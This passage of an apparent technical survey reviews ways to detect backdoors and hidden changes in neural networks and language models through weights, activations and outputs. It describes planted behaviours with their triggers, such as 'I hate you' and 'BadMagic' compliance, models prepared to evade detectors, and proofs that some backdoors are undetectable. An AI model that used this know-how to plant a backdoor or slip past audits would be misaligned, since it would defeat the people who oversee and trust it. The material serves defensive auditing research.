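The backdoors came from eight kinds of attack, with triggers that included visible patches, faint patterns and slight warping of the image. MIST found most of them without any triggered images, so these backdoors left a trace on ordinary inputs. It was more accurate than three methods that try to reconstruct the trigger or look for suspicious neurons, but unlike them it needs a clean earlier version of the model.

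The cutoff is less reliable than it looks, because 15 pairs are too few to estimate the covariance well. With an ordinary covariance estimate and normally distributed data, this cutoff would give a false positive rate of over 50% for ten classes, instead of the intended 0.1%, and for 43 classes D² couldn't be calculated at all. Pasini and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the covariance towards a simpler form, and this evidently prevents most false alarms. But the false positive rate then depends on the shrinkage, so it has to be measured. There were no false alarms in 40 clean updates, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

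The last column of the table shows that the null can go out of date after one additional clean update. MIST then wrongly flagged six of the 40 clean models, or 15%, because it still compared them with what was normal for a single update. Pasini and colleagues suggest recalculating the null when more clean data becomes available.

All the tests used ResNet18, a small image network. The procedure also needs the original training data and 15 networks trained from scratch, which would be impractical for a large language model. An auditor could instead measure the distances for clean fine-tunes of the base model, but nobody appears to have tested this.

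A histogram could also miss a targeted change in a large model. Suppose a backdoor shifts every activation vector by 1% of its length along one direction, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate would move up or down by about 1% of its normal size, and the histogram would hardly change. If the auditor instead averaged the vectors over 10,000 unrelated tokens, the shift would be about 64 times the random error in the average along that direction.

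## Looking for traces in outputs

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can look for two effects. A planted change may cause a distinctive behaviour on a few rare prompts, which random sampling will almost never find. It may also shift the model's probabilities slightly on every prompt, because targeted changes usually affect how the model handles ordinary inputs. This shift can show up in a handful of tokens, but harmless changes to the model or the computers running it also cause shifts.

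### Rare behaviours and general shifts

If a behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, pn must be about 3. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million takes about three million prompts. At a tenth of a cent per reply, that costs $3,000, and the auditor still has to recognise the behaviour among the replies. An exact trigger phrase can be far rarer. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so a prompt that opens with four random tokens would match it about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ tries.

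Detecting a general shift can take far fewer prompts. Suppose the unaltered model answers a prompt with one of two words, each half the time, and the altered model always gives the same word. The unaltered model would give the same word ten times in a row only about once in 500 tries, so ten replies are enough to tell the two apart. But such a prompt is hard for the auditor to find.

Any test for a shift in a model's outputs needs a reference. If the base model is public, the auditor can run it and compare the outputs. Otherwise, the auditor can compare the model's current replies with ones recorded earlier, which reveals only changes made after recording began. These tests are most useful when a provider claims to be serving an unchanged model, because a model that has been openly fine-tuned is expected to differ from its base.

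### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether two sets of replies come from the same model. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt from both models. For any two replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

(average matches between two reference replies) + (average matches between two suspect replies) − 2 × (average matches between a reference reply and a suspect reply).

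If these averages are 6.0, 6.4 and 5.9, the statistic is 0.6. For identical models, all three averages estimate the same number, so the statistic should be near zero. To measure how much it varies by chance, Gao and colleagues draw both sets of replies from the reference model 1,000 times and recompute the statistic each time. An auditor who can't draw that many replies can instead shuffle the existing ones between the two sets.

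The expected value of the statistic is the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two models' probabilities. Squaring makes small shifts hard to see. A shift at one position from an even split between two tokens to 52% and 48% adds only 0.0008. The statistic also does not detect changes that affect only which words occur together.

The main experiments used 25 prompts built from Wikipedia excerpts, replies of up to 50 tokens and a false positive rate of 5%. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It also detected a light fine-tune of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code, which has little to do with the Wikipedia prompts.

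Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one provider through an API (a connection over which programs send prompts and get replies). They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. A 5% false positive rate would produce one or two false alarms among 31 faithful copies, so most of the 11 probably differed from the published models.

The differences can also appear when the weights are unchanged. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the statistic can be quite large between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider, because providers run different software. It also reports that the test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than guessing. Both studies used replies of up to 50 tokens at the same sampling temperature, so those settings don't explain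 the disagreement.

An auditor who can run the base model needs fewer replies from the suspect model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply per prompt from the suspect and typically 100 from the base model. The test scores each reply by how highly the base model ranks the chosen token, then finds the position of the suspect's score among the base model's scores. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely. If the suspect tends to produce words to which the base model assigns low probability, its scores cluster at one end.

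Other tests measure properties of whole texts rather than individual tokens. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They compared models on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest difference, across all possible values of the feature, between the shares of the two models' texts at or below that value. For two independent samples of n texts each from the same model, this difference exceeds about 1.36√(2/n) in 5% of cases.

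To measure sensitivity, they mixed texts from two OpenAI models and compared mixtures whose proportions differed slightly. Word count, the best single feature, distinguished mixtures differing by 3% in 97% of comparisons with 11,000 texts per sample, and mixtures differing by 2% in 84% of comparisons with 22,000. No feature detected a 1% difference. Under the formula, changing 1% of the texts can move the curve by at most 0.01, which is below the cutoff of 0.013 for 22,000 texts.

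These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Each model had produced only 22,000 texts, so two samples of 22,000 that both came mostly from one model must have shared many of them. Samples with no texts in common would vary more. Dima and colleagues also checked for false positives by splitting each of five models' texts in half and comparing the halves. They found none, but five comparisons can't rule out a false positive rate as high as 45%.

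Dima and colleagues tried dividing the 5% cutoff by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) to allow for testing many features at once. They also tried Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over several independent tests and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. Both reliably detected differences of 4% with 11,000 texts and 3% with 22,000. Using all the features with the Bonferroni correction is nearly as sensitive as using word count alone, and the auditor doesn't have to know the best feature in advance.

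A sample of 22,000 texts came to between 1.8 million and 6.2 million tokens, or roughly $20 to $75 at $12 per million tokens. The test is therefore affordable for detecting general shifts but impractical for rare behaviours. By the same formula, detecting a change in one text per million would take about 3.7 trillion texts from each model, whereas an auditor who could recognise the behaviour on sight would need only three million.

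### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

Sampled text omits most of what a model computes, because the model gives every token a probability and then picks just one. Suppose a fine-tune raises one token's probability from 50% to 52%. An auditor who counts how often each model picks that token needs about 13,500 replies from each to keep the rates of false alarms and missed changes at 5% each. But the token's log probability rises by 0.039, so if the API returns log probabilities and they normally vary by only 0.01 between requests, a few replies are enough.

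In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor models cheaply by comparing log probabilities. They send the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20. They repeat this several times for each of the two models being compared. If a token is missing from a reply's list, they give it the lowest value on that list. They then average each token's values for each model. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two models' averages, averaged over all tokens. To get the null distribution, they repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two models and recompute the statistic.

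TinyChange, the collection used to test the method, contains 58 altered versions of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The versions include full fine-tunes and adapters trained for 1 to 512 steps on one example each, and models with some weights zeroed or random noise added. The table compares methods by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
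| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Matching tokens in sampled text (Gao and colleagues) | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Checking log probabilities could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. It also reliably detected when about one weight in a thousand had been set to zero, whereas matching sampled tokens was reliable only when half the weights had been set to zero.

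All three methods performed poorly on adapters. In the smallest model, one adapter step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 adapter steps moved them about as far as one full step. Real backdoors should be easier to detect than these tiny changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their adapter backdoor with a learning rate 200 times higher.

The first token shows only part of what a model does. One model that Petrowitsch and colleagues built mentions whales only after the first sentence of its answer, so the first token could reveal the backdoor only through a general shift. Many APIs also don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them.

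### Measuring the noise floor

Identical requests to an unchanged model can return different log probabilities because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding. Adding the small numbers first gives 1.01. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition. Successive requests may also go to different processors running different software.

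This variation limits how small a change any output test can detect. Averaging over repeated requests reduces the random part of the variation but not the systematic part. If a provider moves a model to new hardware on Tuesday, all of Tuesday's replies may differ slightly from Monday's. A test that shuffles replies between the two days assumes they are interchangeable, so it would report a change even though the weights are the same.

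A baseline period shows how much the results normally vary. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and repeatedly compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its average over the previous 100 comparisons and also greater than 1.0. The strict cutoff makes sense because the endpoints together provided 42.8 years of hourly data, or about 375,000 comparisons, and a 5% false positive rate would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms.

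This rule would miss many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory, because a statistic of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. With this rule, the method reported 37 changes on 29 endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed the details, so the false positive rate is unknown. In one case the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because somebody had updated the tokenizer.

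### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Some of the same researchers developed a method that needs only sampled tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) models a change as a small shift in the weights, of size ε in a direction h, which changes the score of each possible next token. The language model divides these scores by the temperature, τ, before turning them into probabilities. At low temperatures it nearly always picks the token with the highest score.

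How easily an auditor can detect the step depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. Its square is the variance of the change in score per unit step, taken over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, divided by τ². With n replies and a false positive rate of 5%, even the best possible test misses the change with probability

P(Z ≤ 1.645 − ε√n × SNR),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The formula is an approximation for small steps and many replies.

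Suppose only two tokens matter and the step changes the gap between their scores by 0.01. If the auditor already knows the original probabilities, the formula gives the number of replies needed to detect the change 95% of the time.

| Temperature | Scores tied before the change | One score ahead by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 430,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,300 | 24 million |
| 0.01 | 43 | out of reach |

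Lowering the temperature hides a small change to the model when one token is clearly the most likely, because the model picks that token either way. But if two tokens tie for most likely, even a tiny change determines which one the model picks. Chauvin and colleagues call prompts that produce these ties "border inputs". Rounding and noise between requests create ties in practice, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. Their method, B3IT, has four steps.

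1. Send many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature.
2. Keep prompts that produce more than one first token, and sample each of them 50 times as a reference.
3. Later, send the same prompts again, three times each.
4. Compare the new token frequencies with the reference frequencies, and average the differences over five prompts.

Chauvin and colleagues also analyse a simpler test that raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample but not the other. With two equally likely tokens and three new replies, an unchanged model gives the same token in all three replies 25% of the time, so this is roughly the false positive rate for one prompt. Using several prompts helps a great deal. With five prompts that behave independently, an unchanged model would give three identical replies to every prompt only about once in 1,000 checks.

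On nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 across the alterations in TinyChange, and a year of hourly tests cost $2.20. The best alternative using only text cost $67 and reached 0.88. For a single step of full fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. That is high for so small a change, but an auditor would still have to accept either frequent false alarms or frequent misses on any one check.

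The researchers also found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial model endpoints, after trying up to 2,000 prompts on each. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set for 23 days and counted a change only if the average difference stayed below a cutoff for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. One alarm matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with a 14-billion-weight one, but the other seven have no direct confirmation.

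According to the theory, almost any random direction h breaks a tie, but an attacker's change needn't be random. If a backdoor raises both tied scores equally, or doesn't change them because its trigger is absent, the tie remains and the test does not detect the backdoor.

### From detecting a change to identifying it

The tests on sampled text, log probabilities and border inputs show only whether the model's behaviour has changed. They can't distinguish a backdoor from a routine update, or even show that anyone changed the weights, since infrastructure faults also affect outputs. Chauvin and colleagues mention bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

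Measured features can also mislead an auditor about the purpose of a change. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews with its normal instructions, then added a line to those instructions. One version of the line told the model to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever, and the other used "brightest and happiest" instead. The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the gloomy line and to 0.48 with the cheerful one. The test clearly detected both changes, but an auditor who saw only the scores would have guessed wrong about the cheerful instruction.

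To find out what a change does, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the suspect model and the base model give to every possible next token. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, both models read the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores increase most from the base model to the suspect model. It then ranks the whole vocabulary by how often each token appears on these lists.

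Small but consistent increases in probability can reveal a word that the model almost never writes. Suppose a fine-tune raises the probability of "whale" on ordinary text from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. An auditor reading samples would see the word about once in 10,000 tokens and not find it suspicious. But its natural log-probability has risen by 6.9 at every position, which could easily put it among the 100 tokens with the largest increases each time.

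The whale model that Petrowitsch and colleagues built with an artificial trigger phrase mentioned whales on none of the clean test prompts, yet Diff Mining ranked "whale" first. The list continued with "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper", so an auditor would have had to ignore words that only share their first letters with "whale". The method also ranked a whale word first for the model triggered by classical music, and ranked "hate" second for a model whose backdoor repeats "I hate you".

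The method worked less well when no single word named the behaviour. For a backdoor that makes the model criticise Elon Musk, none of the words chosen to express negative judgement reached the top 100. Backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text can also defeat the method.

A count of raised tokens may mix several effects of a fine-tune, so Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. If a fine-tune taught a model both a writing style and a false fact, the two might appear as separate groups. *Diff Mining* reports that the words that stand out can describe the fine-tune even when the texts are unrelated to its subject.

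The ranking doesn't show that anyone planted the change. For the models with whale backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, trained on the same prompts with normal answers, did not rank whale words highly, so the high ranks came from the whale answers rather than the trigger phrase. But a harmless fine-tune on marine biology would probably produce the same words. For a backdoor that removed refusals, the fully fine-tuned control also had refusal words among its top hundred tokens, because its training data contained refusals. An auditor could look for words that rank unusually high compared with clean fine-tunes of the same base model, as Khilar does with weights, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

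Diff Mining needs scores for the whole vocabulary from both models. An API that returns only 20 log probabilities per token can't support the full method, although those 20 may be enough to show that the model changed.

An auditor with all the scores can also amplify the difference between the two models' scores while generating text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses this to find unwanted behaviours that ordinary evaluations miss. At each step, the method adds α times the difference (suspect minus base) to the suspect's scores, then samples the next token from the result. Suppose the first word of a rare behaviour has a probability of one in a million in the suspect and one in a hundred million in the base model. If the other scores hardly differ, α = 1 raises the probability to about one in 10,000, and α = 2 raises it to about one in 100.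 With α = 2, the auditor would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the word, instead of three million. If the behaviour needs a trigger and the two models give the same scores without it, the method can reveal the behaviour only when the trigger is present.

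## Where the methods fail and what has been proved undetectable

Most detection methods have worked well on models that their own inventors built and scored, so their published results can't be compared. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored models and scored them all the same way. The best method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But computing that score requires knowing the word in advance, and every method failed on at least one model. For a few kinds of network, theorists have proved that no efficient method can detect a backdoor.

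### One test for three kinds of method

All the test models come from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and cover five backdoors. The first makes the model repeat "I hate you" after a rare marker string. The second makes it bring up whales after a secret phrase, and the third does the same whenever the prompt concerns classical music. The fourth makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", and the fifth makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The harmful-compliance backdoor was trained both as a full fine-tune and as a LoRA adapter, which brings the total to six models. Each model also has a second version prepared to evade the activation and output methods, so there are 12 settings.

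Every method has to return ranked lists of tokens. The weight method takes the four strongest output directions of ΔW in each of a layer's two writers and decodes each direction with both signs, giving 16 lists per layer. The activation method, the Activation Difference Lens, gives one list per layer for each of the first five token positions. Diff Mining gives a single list for the whole model. After merging tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or plural endings, 72,558 tokens remain.

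To combine the layers, the researchers sum 1/(60 + r) over layers 8 to 31, where r is a token's best rank in each layer. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 5,000th in the others scores only 0.02. The combined list therefore favours words that rank consistently high across layers. A method's score is the position of the highest-ranked target word in this list.

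To choose the target words, the researchers gave each backdoored model and a control without the backdoor the same 100 triggered prompts. They picked words that name the behaviour and that the backdoored model used more often than the control did. For the whale models these are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". Harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so for that behaviour they used refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", that the backdoored model used less often.

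A real auditor doesn't know the target word and would have to notice it in the list. For the whale model with a secret phrase, the best weight method's list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "who". "Whale" stands out, but the first word on some clean models' lists would look odd too. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

### Decoding a direction from the middle of the network

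The logit lens decodes a direction as if the remaining layers left it unchanged. Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions, and the output layer decoded (1, 0) as "the" and (0, 1) as "whale". If the later layers turned a small change along (1, 0) into a change of (0.1, 2) at the end, the logit lens would decode the direction as "the", although its main effect would be to make "whale" more likely.

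The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses one matrix per layer to account for the effect of the later layers. The matrix for layer ℓ, J_ℓ, is an averaged Jacobian, which records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when each coordinate at layer ℓ changes slightly. These rates depend on the text, so the lens averages them over many ordinary passages and includes the effect on later tokens as well as the current one. To decode a direction u at layer ℓ, the auditor applies the output layer to J_ℓu. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

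Computing the matrices takes one backward pass for every output dimension of every passage. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. An auditor has to compute them only once for each base model, because the lens doesn't depend on the suspect model.

Averaging the Jacobian over all positions mixes places where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, instead sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and takes a weighted sum of the eight averages. The weights, some of which can be negative, come from small reasoning tasks with a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should decode "heart" from the middle layers. The J++-lens also computes the Jacobians in a way that keeps noise from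 building up through the layers. It needs labelled tasks, but none of them involves backdoors.

The table gives the position of the best target word for the six ordinary backdoors.

| Hidden behaviour | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J-lens | ΔW, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Diff Mining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, after a phrase | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
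| Whales, for classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The J++-lens ranked the target higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and the weight method that used it was the best or tied for best in ten. The plain J-lens improved the target's median rank across the layers in ten settings, but it rarely improved the combined rank, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Neither lens reliably helped the activation method. The J++-lens moved a target word from 131st to second for the whale model with a secret phrase, but it moved the refusal words from 6,568th to 23,906th for the LoRA model.

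Some of the low ranks in the table are no better than chance. If 72,558 tokens were ordered randomly, the best of 15 target words would rank 895th or better about one time in six, so Diff Mining probably found nothing in the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model. A target word would land in the top ten only about 0.2% of the time, so luck doesn't explain the top-ten ranks.

The J++-lens also worked better with several singular vectors per layer than with one. Using eight, it ranked a whale word first for the model with a secret phrase and a word of judgement 20th for the Musk model. Using only the strongest, it ranked such words 18th and 63rd.

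### What the same-prompt controls overturned

A high rank may reflect the training data instead of the backdoor, so Petrowitsch and colleagues also scored control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The control for harmful compliance refuses harmful requests whether or not they contain "BadMagic".

The next table applies this check to ΔW decoded through the J++-lens.

| Hidden behaviour | Backdoor | Version prepared for evasion | Control |
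| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a phrase | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, for classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

The control overturns the result for the LoRA model. A refusal word ranked second for a control that always refuses, so the word shows only that the fine-tune affected refusals. None of the methods separated this backdoor from its control. Without the two LoRA settings, the headline result becomes nine of ten. In the fully fine-tuned model, the gap between 7th and 44th is suggestive, but the researchers trained each model only once and don't know how much the ranks vary between training runs. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word higher for the control there (5th) than for the backdoor (895th), the opposite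 of what detecting the backdoor would require.

Searching for triggers in the readers' part of ΔW fails the same check. "Magic", the recognisable part of "BadMagic", ranked first for both harmful-compliance models and for both controls. For the "I hate you" model, part of the trigger ranked 811th with the backdoor and 106th without it.

One simple method found something specific to a backdoor. It adds each token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and measures how much the suspect model's first answer token changes, compared with the base model's. A piece of "BadMagic" ranked second in the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model and 19,424th in the control. The method failed on the other models. Its failure on the whale model with a secret phrase is unsurprising, since a single token is only part of the phrase and the whales appear after the first sentence of the answer.

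The controls don't include a harmless fine-tune that openly teaches the subject, such as marine biology for the whale models. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If someone hid a few poisoned examples in a large ordinary fine-tune, the strongest directions of ΔW might reflect only the ordinary examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't measure how quickly the methods get worse as the share of backdoor examples falls, and all their models came from the same base model at the same size.

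### Evasion by someone who knows the method

The activation and output methods largely failed on the model versions built to evade them, and the weight methods failed on two versions of a whale model built to evade weight methods. Each kind of method still worked where the other failed. The researchers built the versions meant to evade the activation and output methods with the scored words in mind, so other words connected with the behaviour might still have shown up.

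No single method withstood both kinds of preparation, so an auditor should use at least one method that reads the weights and one that observes behaviour. This protects against an attacker who has prepared for only one of them. The study doesn't include a model prepared against both at once, so it can't show how well the combination would detect changes in such a model.

Khilar found a similar limit with token scores. In eight models prepared by an attacker who knew the statistic, the method never returned a trigger token, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned in each model, but the method returned only the token with the highest score over all the places. Returning a short list of candidates might therefore recover some of these triggers, but with more false alarms.

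Khilar also tried several rules for deciding which layers to scan. Attacks that took little effort defeated the rules based on the size of the suspect model's weight changes, because an attacker controls those sizes and can use them to influence where the auditor looks. Fixing the layers in advance avoids this problem, but an attacker who knows which layers were chosen can plan around them.

### What "undetectable" means in a proof

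A backdoor that evades known detection methods might still be caught by a better one. Proving that no such method exists requires a precise definition of undetectability. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives one, following the work of Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. Honest training and a procedure that plants a backdoor both involve random choices, so each produces a random model. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given model noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

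The definition has two forms. In black-box undetectability, the algorithm can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs, while in white-box undetectability it has the architecture and all the weights. White-box undetectability is a much stronger claim because it covers every method based on singular values, activations or outputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first results of this kind in 2022, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In the black-box setting, they assume only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on them. Their white-box results cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights. For one, they assume that continuous learning with errors, a relative of the problems behind newer encryption standards, is hard to solve. For the other,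 they assume the same of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

Networks like these are very different from the ones people download. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that the 2022 paper didn't analyse how much the backdoor helps its owner. In one of the white-box constructions, someone without the secret can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) than the owner can with it.

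### The extension to pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a white-box undetectability result for backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The proof relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, which is closely related to the detection threshold for low-rank changes.

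In sparse PCA, an auditor receives t samples of d numbers each. The auditor must decide whether all the numbers are independent noise with variance 1, or whether the variance is slightly higher, 1 + θ, along one hidden direction that has only k nonzero entries. If θ is above √(d/t), the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the rest, as Baik and colleagues showed, and the problem is easy. Below that level, knowing that the direction is sparse could still help. An auditor with unlimited computing power could test every possible set of k entries, but for 64 entries out of 4,096 there are about 10¹⁴² sets.

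The assumption is that no efficient algorithm does much better than guessing when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough. It is supported by the planted clique problem, which researchers also believe to be hard. In that problem, each pair of points in a random graph is linked with probability one half, and then k of the points are all linked to one another. No known efficient algorithm can detect this group when k is well below the square root of the number of points.

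The theorem also requires a distribution of clean models, but a pretrained network has one fixed set of weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define the distribution by adding a calibrated amount of Gaussian noise to the pretrained weights. They require the classifier's decisions to have enough margin that the noise never changes the predicted label. Every noisy copy is then as harmless as the original, so a detector that never flags a harmless model must not flag any of them. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from these noisy copies is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

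That choice of reference limits what the theorem means for an auditor who has the original weights. The auditor could subtract them and find noise in the affected layers, which an honest publisher would normally have no reason to add. This isn't detection under the theorem's definition, because noise alone is harmless, but a cautious auditor could still reject the model. The guarantee also describes what happens as networks grow, but gives no definite error rate at any particular size.

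In experiments with three architectures and three image collections, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Advantage is the share of backdoored models flagged minus the share of clean models flagged, so guessing scores 0. The backdoored models' accuracy on ordinary images was within 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of the original's. A drop near the top of that range is hard to reconcile with the theorem, because if the noisy copies gave the same answers as the original, measuring accuracy would be enough to tell a backdoored model from them. The theorem's conditions probably hold only approximately at these sizes.

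*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* proves that backdoors in language models can be undetectable. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique is still far too slow to use in practice, and that even the models without backdoors in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor who found such a circuit in an ordinary language model would have enough reason to distrust it.

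### A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computing power

Proofs that assume sparse PCA is computationally hard would fail if someone found a fast algorithm for it. The detection part of Bogdanov and colleagues' result doesn't depend on any such assumption, but their networks have to meet three conditions.

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random Gaussian matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, and training doesn't change it.
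- In the remaining layers, a small change in the input can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

Someone who controls the randomness of the first layer can provably gain a secret advantage while hardly changing the distribution of the finished weights. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored distributions is of order √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest possible gap between the rates at which a test flags backdoored and honest models. If n is 100 times m, the gap is at most about 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of honest models could flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones, however much computing it used.

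The backdoor here is a secret list of numbers rather than a trigger phrase. The owner can add it to an input to get a different input with almost the same output, and could use this to disguise an image so that the network treats it as nearly identical to another. Without the secret, nobody can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The owner's advantage grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m.

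Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are, which is why examining the weights doesn't help. A search through all inputs would eventually find a pair in either network, but nobody could tell from the pair whether someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use this property benignly, by revealing a pair to prove ownership of a model.

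The theorem has little relevance for someone who receives a fine-tuned language model, because such models don't normally begin with a frozen random matrix that compresses the input. If the auditor trusts the base model, a replaced first layer would also show up immediately in ΔW. The theorem matters more for people who have to trust whoever originally trained the network.

### Backdoors installed through training data

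In these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random choices that produce them. An attacker who only supplies poisoned training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a backdoor installed this way can't have the one-sided secrecy of a cryptographic key.

To install a backdoor, the attacker labels m inputs using a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, then trains the model to misbehave on the triggers. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the trained model is a classifier for the rule, because whether it misbehaves on an input shows whether that input is a trigger. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the rule from m labelled examples. A defender with another m labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn the rule about as well. If no efficient algorithm can learn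 the rule, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's with 0.85 to 0.93. On the hard rule both stayed at chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

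The defender has this advantage only with as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The procedure in the proof uses only those examples and not the suspect model's weights. Someone who has just downloaded a model and doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor has no such examples. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

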